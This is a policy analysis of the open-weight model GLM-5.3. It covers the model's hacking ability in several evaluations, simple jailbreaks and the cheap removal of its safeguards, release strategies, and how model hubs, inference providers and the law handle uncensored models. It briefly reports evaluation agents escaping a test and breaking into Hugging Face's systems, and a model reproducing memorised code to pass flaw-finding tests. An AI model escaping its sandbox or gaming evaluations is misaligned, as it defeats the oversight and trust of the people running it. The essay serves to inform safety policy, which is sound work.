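In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. On 29 September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments see the model as dangerous.

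The CAISI and Anthropic assessments seem to disagree, and their ExploitBench scores look very different. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, explains that CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. The table also includes results from Z.ai and those that Japan's AI Safety Institute published in October.

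| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partial credit, three attempts combined | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Best US result: 100% |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks only, per attempt | 12% (50 of 410) | Mythos Preview: 14% (56 of 410) |
| Japan's institute | Partial credit, one attempt | 52.1% | Opus 4.8: 32.6% |

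The three results with partial credit are fairly close, and Japan's is the lowest, as expected from a single attempt. Anthropic's comparison is also consistent with CAISI's estimate. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so a model that roughly matches it is about four months behind. The gap between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic's researchers also tried the models on real software. One researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's time. At Z.ai's prices, that run would have cost $20.40.

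In late October, the security company Irregular reported testing GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks that it had based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model but far behind the leading closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

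Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a different test, where the model had to find flaws that researchers had added to open-source programs, GLM-5.3 often reproduced the original code from memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Recalling the original lets a model spot what has changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Closed models do this too. However, memory cannot explain the unknown browser flaws, so at least part of the ability is real.

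Japan's AI safety institute nearly missed how much better GLM-5.3 was than its predecessor at writing attack code. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 out of 16, well below the 2.80 that the institute had given GLM-5.2. The testers checked the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test and ran it again, and the model scored 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 under the same conditions. The new model reached the most advanced stage of attack on eight tasks and the old one on none.

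A developer who stopped after the first run would have concluded that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. An attacker can keep changing the set-up until something works, so a low score is reassuring only if the testers have tried about as hard as an attacker would. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks it.

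It also warned against reading too much into the high score. The test used one component of Chrome without the browser's other protections, and the flaws were already public, so the results do not show that the model can break into an ordinary user's computer. By early October, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

### How well its safeguards held

GLM-5.3 declines when someone openly asks it to attack a critical system, and before any editing it refused more than 90 per cent of the clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. These refusals are probably enough to deter some casual misusers.

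GLM-5.3's refusals offer little protection against persistent users. Anthropic tried three simple ways of getting round them, 50 times each, in a simulated setting. GLM-5.3 complied in 64 to 100 per cent of these tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two of the three attacks need more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers, so part of the difference reflects how people access the models and isn't evidence that Claude's training is better.

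Anthropic also made a version of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed. According to Vonk, this cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The stripped model refused between 2 and 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests and did as well as before on science questions. With 753 billion parameters, GLM-5.3 is far too big for the home computers on which most people would use a removal tool, but a company or a criminal group could easily afford to strip it.

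Attackers may not need to strip the model's safeguards to use it against software. Irregular used the official version, which refused none of the 13 tasks, and CAISI had seen the same with GLM-5.2. The original and stripped models are therefore about equally dangerous for such attacks. A test that used only openly malicious questions would have found working safeguards and missed the model's willingness to carry out these tasks.

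Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That is a fair description for hacking, but it goes too far if it means that the model never refuses. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to be careful with its wording and choice of tests, but a weaker reason to doubt the main findings. CAISI, Irregular and Japan's institute all found strong hacking skills, and Irregular independently found that the safeguards did not hinder hacking.

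### What open release offers in return

Anthropic concedes in its report that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. The model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had already helped Hugging Face analyse a break-in to its systems after closed models refused to do so. The intruders were OpenAI evaluation agents that had escaped from a test, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An organisation that relied entirely on closed models would have had to ask their providers for an exception during the emergency.

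Z.ai argues that good defensive tools should be available to smaller security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, not only to organisations selected by a few American companies. It promised to audit some open-source projects and give their developers access to the model. The argument has some force, because many large companies rely on software maintained by a handful of unpaid people. But it is a stronger argument for giving those people access than for giving everyone the weights.

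Open-weight models are also cheap. On one index of general ability, GLM-5.3 scored 60 and cost $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and cost $2.34. For a business that handles thousands of routine documents, three extra points may not justify paying more than three times as much. Competition from open models probably also limits what providers of closed models can charge, although none of the tests measured this.

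Researchers also benefit from open weights. Most of what is known about how models produce refusals and how long safeguards last comes from experiments on them. Arditi and colleagues and the teams that tested defences against Heretic could not have done their work through a company's website. Developers of closed models can study their own systems, but outsiders have to trust the results they report.

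Independence from a few companies is the hardest benefit to measure. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, points out that nobody can withdraw a local model, raise its price or quietly change it. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution. Both have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people run open models on.

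Releasing weights has large benefits for most models, and nearly all of these benefits remain if developers withhold only the few models that are most dangerous without safeguards. Vonk came to a similar view after reading the reports on GLM-5.3. Developers cannot withdraw weights once they are released, which protects users but also prevents developers from cutting off people who misuse the model. This matters more as models become more capable.

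### Choosing how to release

A developer with a worrying test result can do more than publish the weights or keep them.

| Option | Example | Who could strip the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | gpt-oss | Anyone with the hardware | No |
| Delay with early access for defenders | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, once the delay ends | Only during the delay |
| Smaller or filtered model | GLM-5.3 Flash (smaller) | Anyone, but they may gain less | No |
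| Vetted access | Mythos 5 | Nobody, unless the weights leak | Yes |
| No release | Models for internal use only | Nobody, unless the weights leak | Yes |

Full release makes sense when the worst version that testers can build is not very dangerous, or adds little to what people can already download. OpenAI made roughly this case for gpt-oss. The second reason is weaker because the models people can already download keep changing.

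Delaying the release of weights helps with dangers that somebody can fix in the meantime. Software flaws are the best example, because a patch protects people from every later attacker who would have used the same flaw. The delay has to be long enough for patches to reach users, and two weeks rarely is. A delay does almost nothing about biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take years. It also does almost nothing about sexual images of real people, because no patch can prevent them.

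A model's small size doesn't reliably protect against misuse. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the full model, and it still built the $20.40 attack on Chrome. General ability is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Kimi K3 tied with GLM-5.3 on the general index but scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, and it didn't achieve full control on any of the 41 tasks in the British and American tests. A developer therefore has to test for the particular danger that worries it. Filtering the training data is a more promising protection, though it looks better for biology than for hacking.

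Vetted access keeps the weights on the developer's computers, where filters and account checks still work. Removal tools can't be used on the model because nobody can download it. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, and OpenAI requires organisations to register for its most capable hacking models. But the developer decides who counts as a legitimate defender, and may exclude a small charity or a foreign university. Giving outside researchers deeper access under contract could preserve some of the scientific benefit of releasing weights.

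Withholding a model altogether gives up the most, and may achieve less than it seems to if another developer is about to publish a similar one. A commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes keeping dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on better cybersecurity. This is probably right over several years, but the open models that AISI tested in 2026 trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, and defenders can patch a lot of software in that time. The case for restraint is strongest when a developer's model is well ahead of every other open one, as GLM-5.3 was at hacking, and weak when the developer is in second or third place.

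For a model like GLM-5.3, giving only vetted users access for several months and then using new tests to decide whether to release the weights would have been better than a fixed two-week delay. Z.ai would have given up some publicity and customers, but it could still have published the weights later, and it cannot withdraw them now that they are public.

### What the law asks of developers

The European Union has the most demanding rules in force. Its AI Act covers any developer, European or foreign, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act exempts models with a free and open-source licence from some of the paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk, and the European Commission can add other models based on their capabilities.

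The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Under the Act, these duties apply to new models from August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026 with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't mention models whose safeguards have been removed. But companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying it promise safeguards that are robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they distribute the model. Read literally, this promise is hard to keep for any company that publishes weights.

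Some of the duties are hard to apply to open weights. A developer cannot easily report incidents on computers it has no access to. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private machines. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer is usually the only one with duties under these rules.

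The threshold may also miss dangerous models. By the usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text, a model like GLM-5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, would cross it after about 42 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 40 × 10^9) ≈ 42 × 10^12

Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the model crossed the threshold for total training calculations. A change in the later stages of training made it good at hacking but added little to that total. The Commission's power to designate models by their abilities is therefore more important here than the threshold.

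The US federal government relies mostly on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing leading models before release, and a classified process for deciding which models' cyber abilities are advanced enough to qualify. Companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, citing the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

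An early review is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because once the weights are published, the findings can only be used to warn people. But the framework gives a Chinese company little reason to take part. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 more than two weeks after the weights were released.

Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer describes these powers as depending on how advanced or dangerous a model is, so they would cover open-weight models unless the final definitions exclude them.

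Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would affect open releases most directly, by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on open weights would depend largely on how the regulator used its power to block models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability might not apply when a model stripped of its safeguards does exactly what a criminal tells it to do.

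These proposals could stop American developers from publishing model weights, but not a developer in Beijing from publishing them there. Chinese companies might then be the only source of the most capable open weights. Whether that would be safer depends on how many users would switch to Chinese models and whether Chinese developers also became more cautious.

### Testing for removal before release

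Hadley's more modest proposal is that developers try to remove the safeguards from a frontier open-weight model before release and publish the result. No rule in Europe or the United States requires exactly this. The test is also cheap, since Anthropic's work on one of the largest open models cost $4,400 and Young's searches on much smaller ones cost a few dollars each.

A pass-or-fail test of whether safeguards can be removed would tell officials little, because nearly every current model would fail. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 models they tested. A more useful report would give the cost of removal, how often the stripped model still refuses requests, and how much ability it loses. It would also give the stripped model's scores on dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, to show whether the removal matters.

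Publishing the test results would not help attackers much if the developer left out the exact method, because attackers can already remove the model's safeguards and see the results for themselves. Customers, governments and companies that host the model would get information they now have to find on their own or, as with GLM-5.3, from a competitor a month later. Outsiders should repeat at least some of the tests, and a model that fails on dangerous abilities should go to vetted users first. Developers are unlikely to do this voluntarily while their competitors release models without doing so, which is the best argument for making the test compulsory.

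## Controls on model hubs, tool hosts and inference providers

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies largely decide how easy the model is to find, alter and use. Model hubs store copies of the weights, code-sharing sites host the removal tools, and inference providers run models for people who lack the hardware. All of these companies can refuse to serve a user, which the original developer can no longer do.

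### What Hugging Face bans

Hugging Face's content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and material that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, records both clauses in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Lin and colleagues describe uploading an uncensored model as a breach of the policy, but the journalist Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for attacks.

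Stokel-Walker's reading is more convincing for the first clause, which depends on purpose, because few uploaders in Lin and colleagues' own data advertised help with cyberattacks. The second clause is harder to apply because uncensored models will write malicious code on request, but so will some models with their safeguards intact. A ban on every model that does this would cover GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face staff used to analyse a break-in.

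Another rule, which fits uncensored models better, requires users to take appropriate steps before uploading anything to minimise the risk that others will use it to produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Someone who removes all of a model's refusals has increased that risk, and it is hard to see what other steps could make up for it. But ConductAtlas describes the rule as a duty on all users in one place and on Australian users in another, so it may not apply everywhere.

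Much of the rest of the policy is based on consent. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the company wants to respect people's consent to what they see and to how others represent them. This principle works well for sexual images of real, identifiable people who have not agreed to them, but it gives little guidance on a text model that answers questions about explosives.

### How the company enforces its rules

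In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive hacking. According to Stokel-Walker, the same uploader still had several models on the site advertised as unrestricted or abliterated. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which the uploader claimed refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Other accounts offered models for attacks, and the makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in their tests.

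Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. It may have received a complaint about only that model, or it may have objected to the name. If the name was the reason, an uploader could satisfy the company just by renaming the model.

Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face does not proactively restrict uncensored models and acts only when users report them. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion on the site. Some people will not want to complain in front of the uploader and the model's fans, and the discussion may draw more attention to the model.

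A hub that enforces vague rules unevenly will also have trouble showing that it isn't giving in to pressure. In an older case, Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. This happened weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked the site, though 404 Media did not establish that the two events were connected.

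Hugging Face may soon have more money for moderation, because Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy it for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would remain an open platform and support open-weight models "from every model builder". The promise does not specify which modified versions of those models the site will host. Nvidia profits when people run open models on its chips, so it has little commercial reason to restrict them, although a crime traced to a model on its own site would damage its reputation.

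### Labels, access conditions and search ranking

The mildest control would require uploaders to label any model whose refusals they have removed. A label would help a school or business avoid choosing such a model by mistake, but it would not stop anyone who wanted one. Labels take seconds to add and place no burden on legitimate users. Thousands of uploaders already use them voluntarily because they want people to find their work.

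If a hub starts hiding or deleting labelled models, uploaders will stop labelling them, and the hub will lose its easiest way to find them. Similarly, 404 Media found that people who moved banned image models of celebrities to Hugging Face gave them names such as "Test model".

A hub can also set conditions for downloading. Stokel-Walker found that users had to accept conditions before downloading one of the versions of GLM-5.3 without safeguards. Such a step stops almost nobody, but requiring proof of identity would deter more people, especially those acting on impulse or afraid that the police could trace them.

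Identity checks would burden honest users too. A university researcher could probably pass one easily, but an independent hobbyist might not. The hub would have to check documents from around the world and store them securely. Intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, so a security tester might reasonably hesitate to give the company a passport scan. Checks would also slow a model's spread without preventing it, because one approved user could post the model on another site.

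If a hub ranked uncensored models lower in search results, someone looking for a general chatbot would be less likely to come across one, but a researcher with a link could still download it. The hub could apply the change automatically to labelled models and easily reverse it. New uploaders would lose the most visibility, because well-known uploaders have followers who go straight to their pages. A few well-known uploaders account for most downloads, so a lower ranking might not reduce the total by much.

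### Screening uploads

Hubs can already check files for hidden malware on a very large scale. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that an outside researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found malicious software in five, including two that their uploader advertised as uncensored. People had downloaded the five 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. Such screening protects people who want uncensored models as much as anyone else, and it barely hinders legitimate work.

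A scan like this can't detect missing refusals, because there is no hidden program to find. The hub has to run the model and ask it questions. Lin and colleagues considered this impractical on a large scale, since installing each model takes at least ten minutes. At ten minutes each, installing 3.27 million models would take about 545,000 hours, or 62 years on one machine.

But a large company could use a thousand machines and finish in about 23 days. At $4 an hour per machine, the work would cost about $2.2 million. This is a rough figure, because the largest models would take longer and need several graphics cards each. The total could also be lower, because many models on the site are not language models. The hub could begin with the most popular models, and after the first round it would have to test only new uploads.

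Some evidence suggests that automatic testing can work. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined apps hosted on Hugging Face and found evidence of output moderation in only 3 per cent of them. The group then built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can undress a person in a photograph, and used it to find apps that could. Language models would be harder to test. The tester would have to run them first, whereas the apps were already running, and a program can recognise a nude picture much more easily than it can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

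The hub would also have to decide what counts as failing. If it flagged every model that rarely refuses, it would include early models that never had refusal training and ordinary models that agree to most hacking tasks. Comparing each modified model with its original and flagging a large fall in refusals would be fairer. Even then, a flag should lead to a label or a human review, because automatic judges make mistakes and a security company may have removed some refusals for good reasons.

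### Tracing copies of an edited model

Tracing what a model was derived from would take much less work than testing it. Lin and colleagues' program relied on uploaders' descriptions for this information. To check the program, they tested 84 models chosen at random from those it had identified as uncensored, and found that all 84 were uncensored.

That is a good result, but a sample of 84 cannot rule out a small error rate. If 3.5 per cent of the identified models were actually ordinary, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time. An error rate of 3.5 per cent would mean about 400 mistakes among the 11,598 models that the program identified. That many mistakes would do little harm if a hub only labelled the models, but would be a serious problem if it deleted them.

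Tracing would be most useful for compressed copies, which made up about three-quarters of the models in the study. A hub that had reviewed one edited model could apply the same label or access condition to every copy made from it. Tracing depends on uploaders describing their models honestly, which they might stop doing. But a hub, unlike outside researchers, has the files, so it could compare an edited model directly with the original.

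GitHub's handling of a copyright complaint shows how tracing can go wrong. Van der Sar, in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, describes a notice aimed at four files in a program that unlocked paid features in a gaming app. GitHub applied the notice to every linked copy of the project, more than 100,000 of them, while the original project stayed online without the four files. A hub that took down whole families of models could easily remove harmless ones too, such as a version that someone had retrained to refuse harmful requests again.

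### Takedowns and where banned models go

Hugging Face can also remove a model and close the uploader's account. Removal most affects people who use its site, but it can lead people to host the model elsewhere. The best evidence on how much this happens comes from Civitai, a hub for image models.

In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Users had begun organising an archive before the announcement, and they wrote software to copy banned models to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the models there. The copies had generic names, but people could look up a banned model on a separate website and follow a link to the copy.

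The numbers don't clearly support the common view that this case shows bans are useless. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, had recorded at least 50,000 deleted models, so only about one in ten had turned up on Hugging Face. But the archivists were still adding more, may have stored others elsewhere and probably saved the most popular ones first. Still, someone browsing Hugging Face could no longer find a model by searching for a celebrity's name. Nobody measured the most important figure, how many people gave up looking for the models.

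Civitai's notice period also gave people time to copy the models to Hugging Face, which then did little about the copies. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the copies were still up more than a week after 404 Media's article, and that a few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the material. Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent it links, but left others up and did not ban the accounts. If the two hubs had shared a list of banned files, Hugging Face could have rejected exact copies automatically.

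Language models can be hosted in even more places, since several other hubs already mirror them. Even files that are clearly malware can remain available elsewhere after a takedown. Faisal reports that after Hugging Face disabled the five malicious files found in November 2026, a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models.

Takedowns may still deter casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues, and Civitai's experience is compatible with that view. But tools that automate safeguard removal make takedowns less effective, because people who can't find a model with its safeguards already removed may now be able to make one.

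Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people would misuse an uncensored model, and that takedowns cut the share who can find one from 90 to 30 per cent. If only 2 per cent can remove a model's safeguards themselves, takedowns reduce the number who can get an uncensored model from 9,020 to 3,140. If an automated tool raises that 2 per cent to 40 per cent, takedowns reduce the number only from 9,400 to 5,800. The tool makes takedowns less effective in this example, but they still deny access to 3,600 people.

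Developers can also ask for takedowns if their licences restrict how a model may be used. According to Techyon's *heretic has been served a legal notice by meta inc*, the Heretic project received a legal notice sent on behalf of Meta and withdrew its modified versions of Llama from the repositories it controlled. Techyon is a minor website, and its account needs better confirmation. Licences are an unreliable safety tool because developers decide when to enforce them, and a developer with a permissive licence may have no grounds for complaint.

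How much takedowns disrupt legitimate work depends on whether users can replace the missing models. A security company can take the time to make its own uncensored model, but a student may lose access altogether. Researchers who want to repeat a published experiment need the model it used to stay available. A hub could reduce this disruption by requiring an identity check for access to a model instead of deleting it.

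### Limits on hosting the tools

The removal tools are ordinary software, which people mostly share on code-sharing sites. GitHub bans material that "directly supports unlawful active attack or malware campaigns" and has no legitimate use. Removal tools do not attack computers and have legitimate uses in research, so this rule does not seem to cover them.

If GitHub banned the tools, casual users would find them harder to install. The ban might also slow the updates the tools need to work on new kinds of model. But a tool is far smaller than a model and much easier to copy. Tool makers also plan for takedowns, as Weidmann did with Heretic.

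A ban would also take the tools away from the researchers and developers who use them to test safeguards. GitHub could allow accredited researchers to keep using the tools in private, but small developers and independent testers might not qualify.

American law permits some limits on publishing software. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from distributing a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs, although the court accepted that computer code is a form of speech. Congress had specifically banned such tools, but it has passed no similar law about AI safeguards. The DVD program also spread widely despite the order. Limits on tool hosting therefore do not seem worthwhile, since they would hinder defensive research and do little about copies that people already have.

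### Duties on inference providers

Rules for inference providers would matter most for the largest models, because few people can run those at home, and a provider can still filter its customers' requests and close their accounts.

Model hubs have no control over some providers. The start-up that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusal behavior removed made the edit itself and doesn't offer the weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). No hub has a copy of the edited model to label, screen or remove, so officials would have to deal with the company directly.

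A rule could forbid providers to run models whose safeguards have been removed, but security testers would then need their own hardware. A narrower rule would let providers serve such models to customers whose identity and line of work they have checked. Providers could also keep filters for subjects unrelated to that work, so that a company that tests banks' networks could have the model write attack code but not get advice on nerve agents.

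Checks like these would cost small providers more, relative to their income, than large ones. They would also reduce privacy for customers with lawful but embarrassing interests, such as sexual fiction. A sensible rule would require less of a site that runs a small storytelling model than of one that offers hackers a frontier model with its safeguards removed.

Officials could enforce the rule against services that advertise openly by subscribing and asking test questions. Finding hidden services would take more work, though Lin and colleagues showed that outsiders can do it. A service in a country that does not cooperate could ignore the rule.

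Companies that rent out computers are harder to regulate because they usually don't know what their customers are running. Finding out would require inspecting private data, which would drive away hospitals and businesses. They could instead verify customers who rent enough hardware for the largest models and investigate complaints about them. These checks wouldn't stop someone who rents a single GPU for an hour to edit a small model, since thousands of students rent the same equipment.

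Payment processors may have more influence than any of these companies, as Civitai's change of policy showed. Most of the uncensored websites that Lin and colleagues identified charged for access, so losing card payments would hurt them. But a payment company mainly wants to avoid trouble, so it may block payments for legal sexual fiction as well as for serious abuse. A public rule with a right of appeal would be fairer.

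### What the law asks of modifiers and hosts

The EU's AI Act places few duties on people who edit a model. The European Commission's threshold for taking on a developer's duties is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. A data-centre card that performs 10^15 calculations a second would need more than a century to do that many, while Young's searches took about an hour.

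Abliteration may not count towards the limit, because it changes the weights without training the model. The rule makes sense for a small business that adapts a model to its own needs and could not cope with a developer's paperwork, but it is poorly suited to protecting safeguards. The Commission could add a lighter duty for people who publish a model with its refusals removed, such as labelling it and naming the original. Even that would be difficult to enforce when uploaders use false names and live outside Europe, so hubs would probably have to do most of the enforcement.

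The Act's strictest rules for finished products may also not apply to a company that offers an uncensored chatbot in Europe. Those rules mostly cover listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and general chatbots usually fall outside the list.

Hubs and code-sharing sites also come under the EU's Digital Services Act. A host isn't liable for illegal material that users store if it doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. Governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store. The Act therefore supports takedowns after a complaint much more than compulsory screening of every upload. It also deals mainly with illegal content, and a language model isn't illegal just because it will answer any question.

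The Act does more to make hubs apply their own rules fairly. Hubs must enforce these rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, and must tell affected users why they removed something or lowered its ranking. Hugging Face could have explained the October removal to the uploader while saying nothing to a journalist. But if it removed that model and kept similar ones only because of the name, the decision would be hard to defend. Uploaders can challenge a decision through a certified dispute body, according to ConductAtlas.

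The heaviest duties under the Act, including assessments of wider risks to society, apply to platforms that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Huang puts Hugging Face's developers, researchers and creators at 18 million worldwide. The Act also counts visitors without accounts, but a hub can play a major role in spreading AI models without reaching that threshold.

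In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. A hub that stores users' models has a good argument that Section 230 protects it, although courts developed the rule for posts and messages, not for software that writes new text. The law also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. American hubs can therefore take down uncensored models at little legal risk, and they usually face little risk if they leave them up.

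Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. The intellectual property exception helps explain why a copyright complaint about four files could affect 100,000 projects on GitHub, while a complaint about a dangerous model may lead to nothing. An inference provider has a weaker claim to protection than a hub because it runs the model that produces the text. Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 covers model output.

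### Where people would draw the line

Alan Woodward objects to mass distribution of stripped models but has not called for a complete ban. He told Stokel-Walker that there may need to be "some conversations with the likes of Hugging Face". 何 (2026) reported in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Woodward also accepts that uncensored models help security professionals investigate weaknesses. According to 何, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks that the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

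Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". That is fair, since the person asking decides what to do with an answer. By 何's account, Weidmann also says that most demand comes from legitimate research. That claim fits poorly with what is known about use, because uploaders mostly advertise general uncensored chat and sexual role-play. Those uses are largely legal too, so the better defence of uncensored models is that adults may want them for many harmless reasons, including research.

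Andrew Arditi, whose work made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. People could then adapt a model to their needs without removing every safeguard. Hadetskyi and colleagues' selective edit of Kimi K2 shows that this is possible.

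Hubs could encourage edits that leave some refusals in place. A hub could let anyone download a modified model that still refuses requests about weapons and child abuse, but require an identity check for models with no refusals left. The hub would have to test uploaders' claims, and selective edits currently take an expert. But software that automatically removes every refusal could probably be adapted to keep some, and uploaders who want a large audience would then have a reason to use it.
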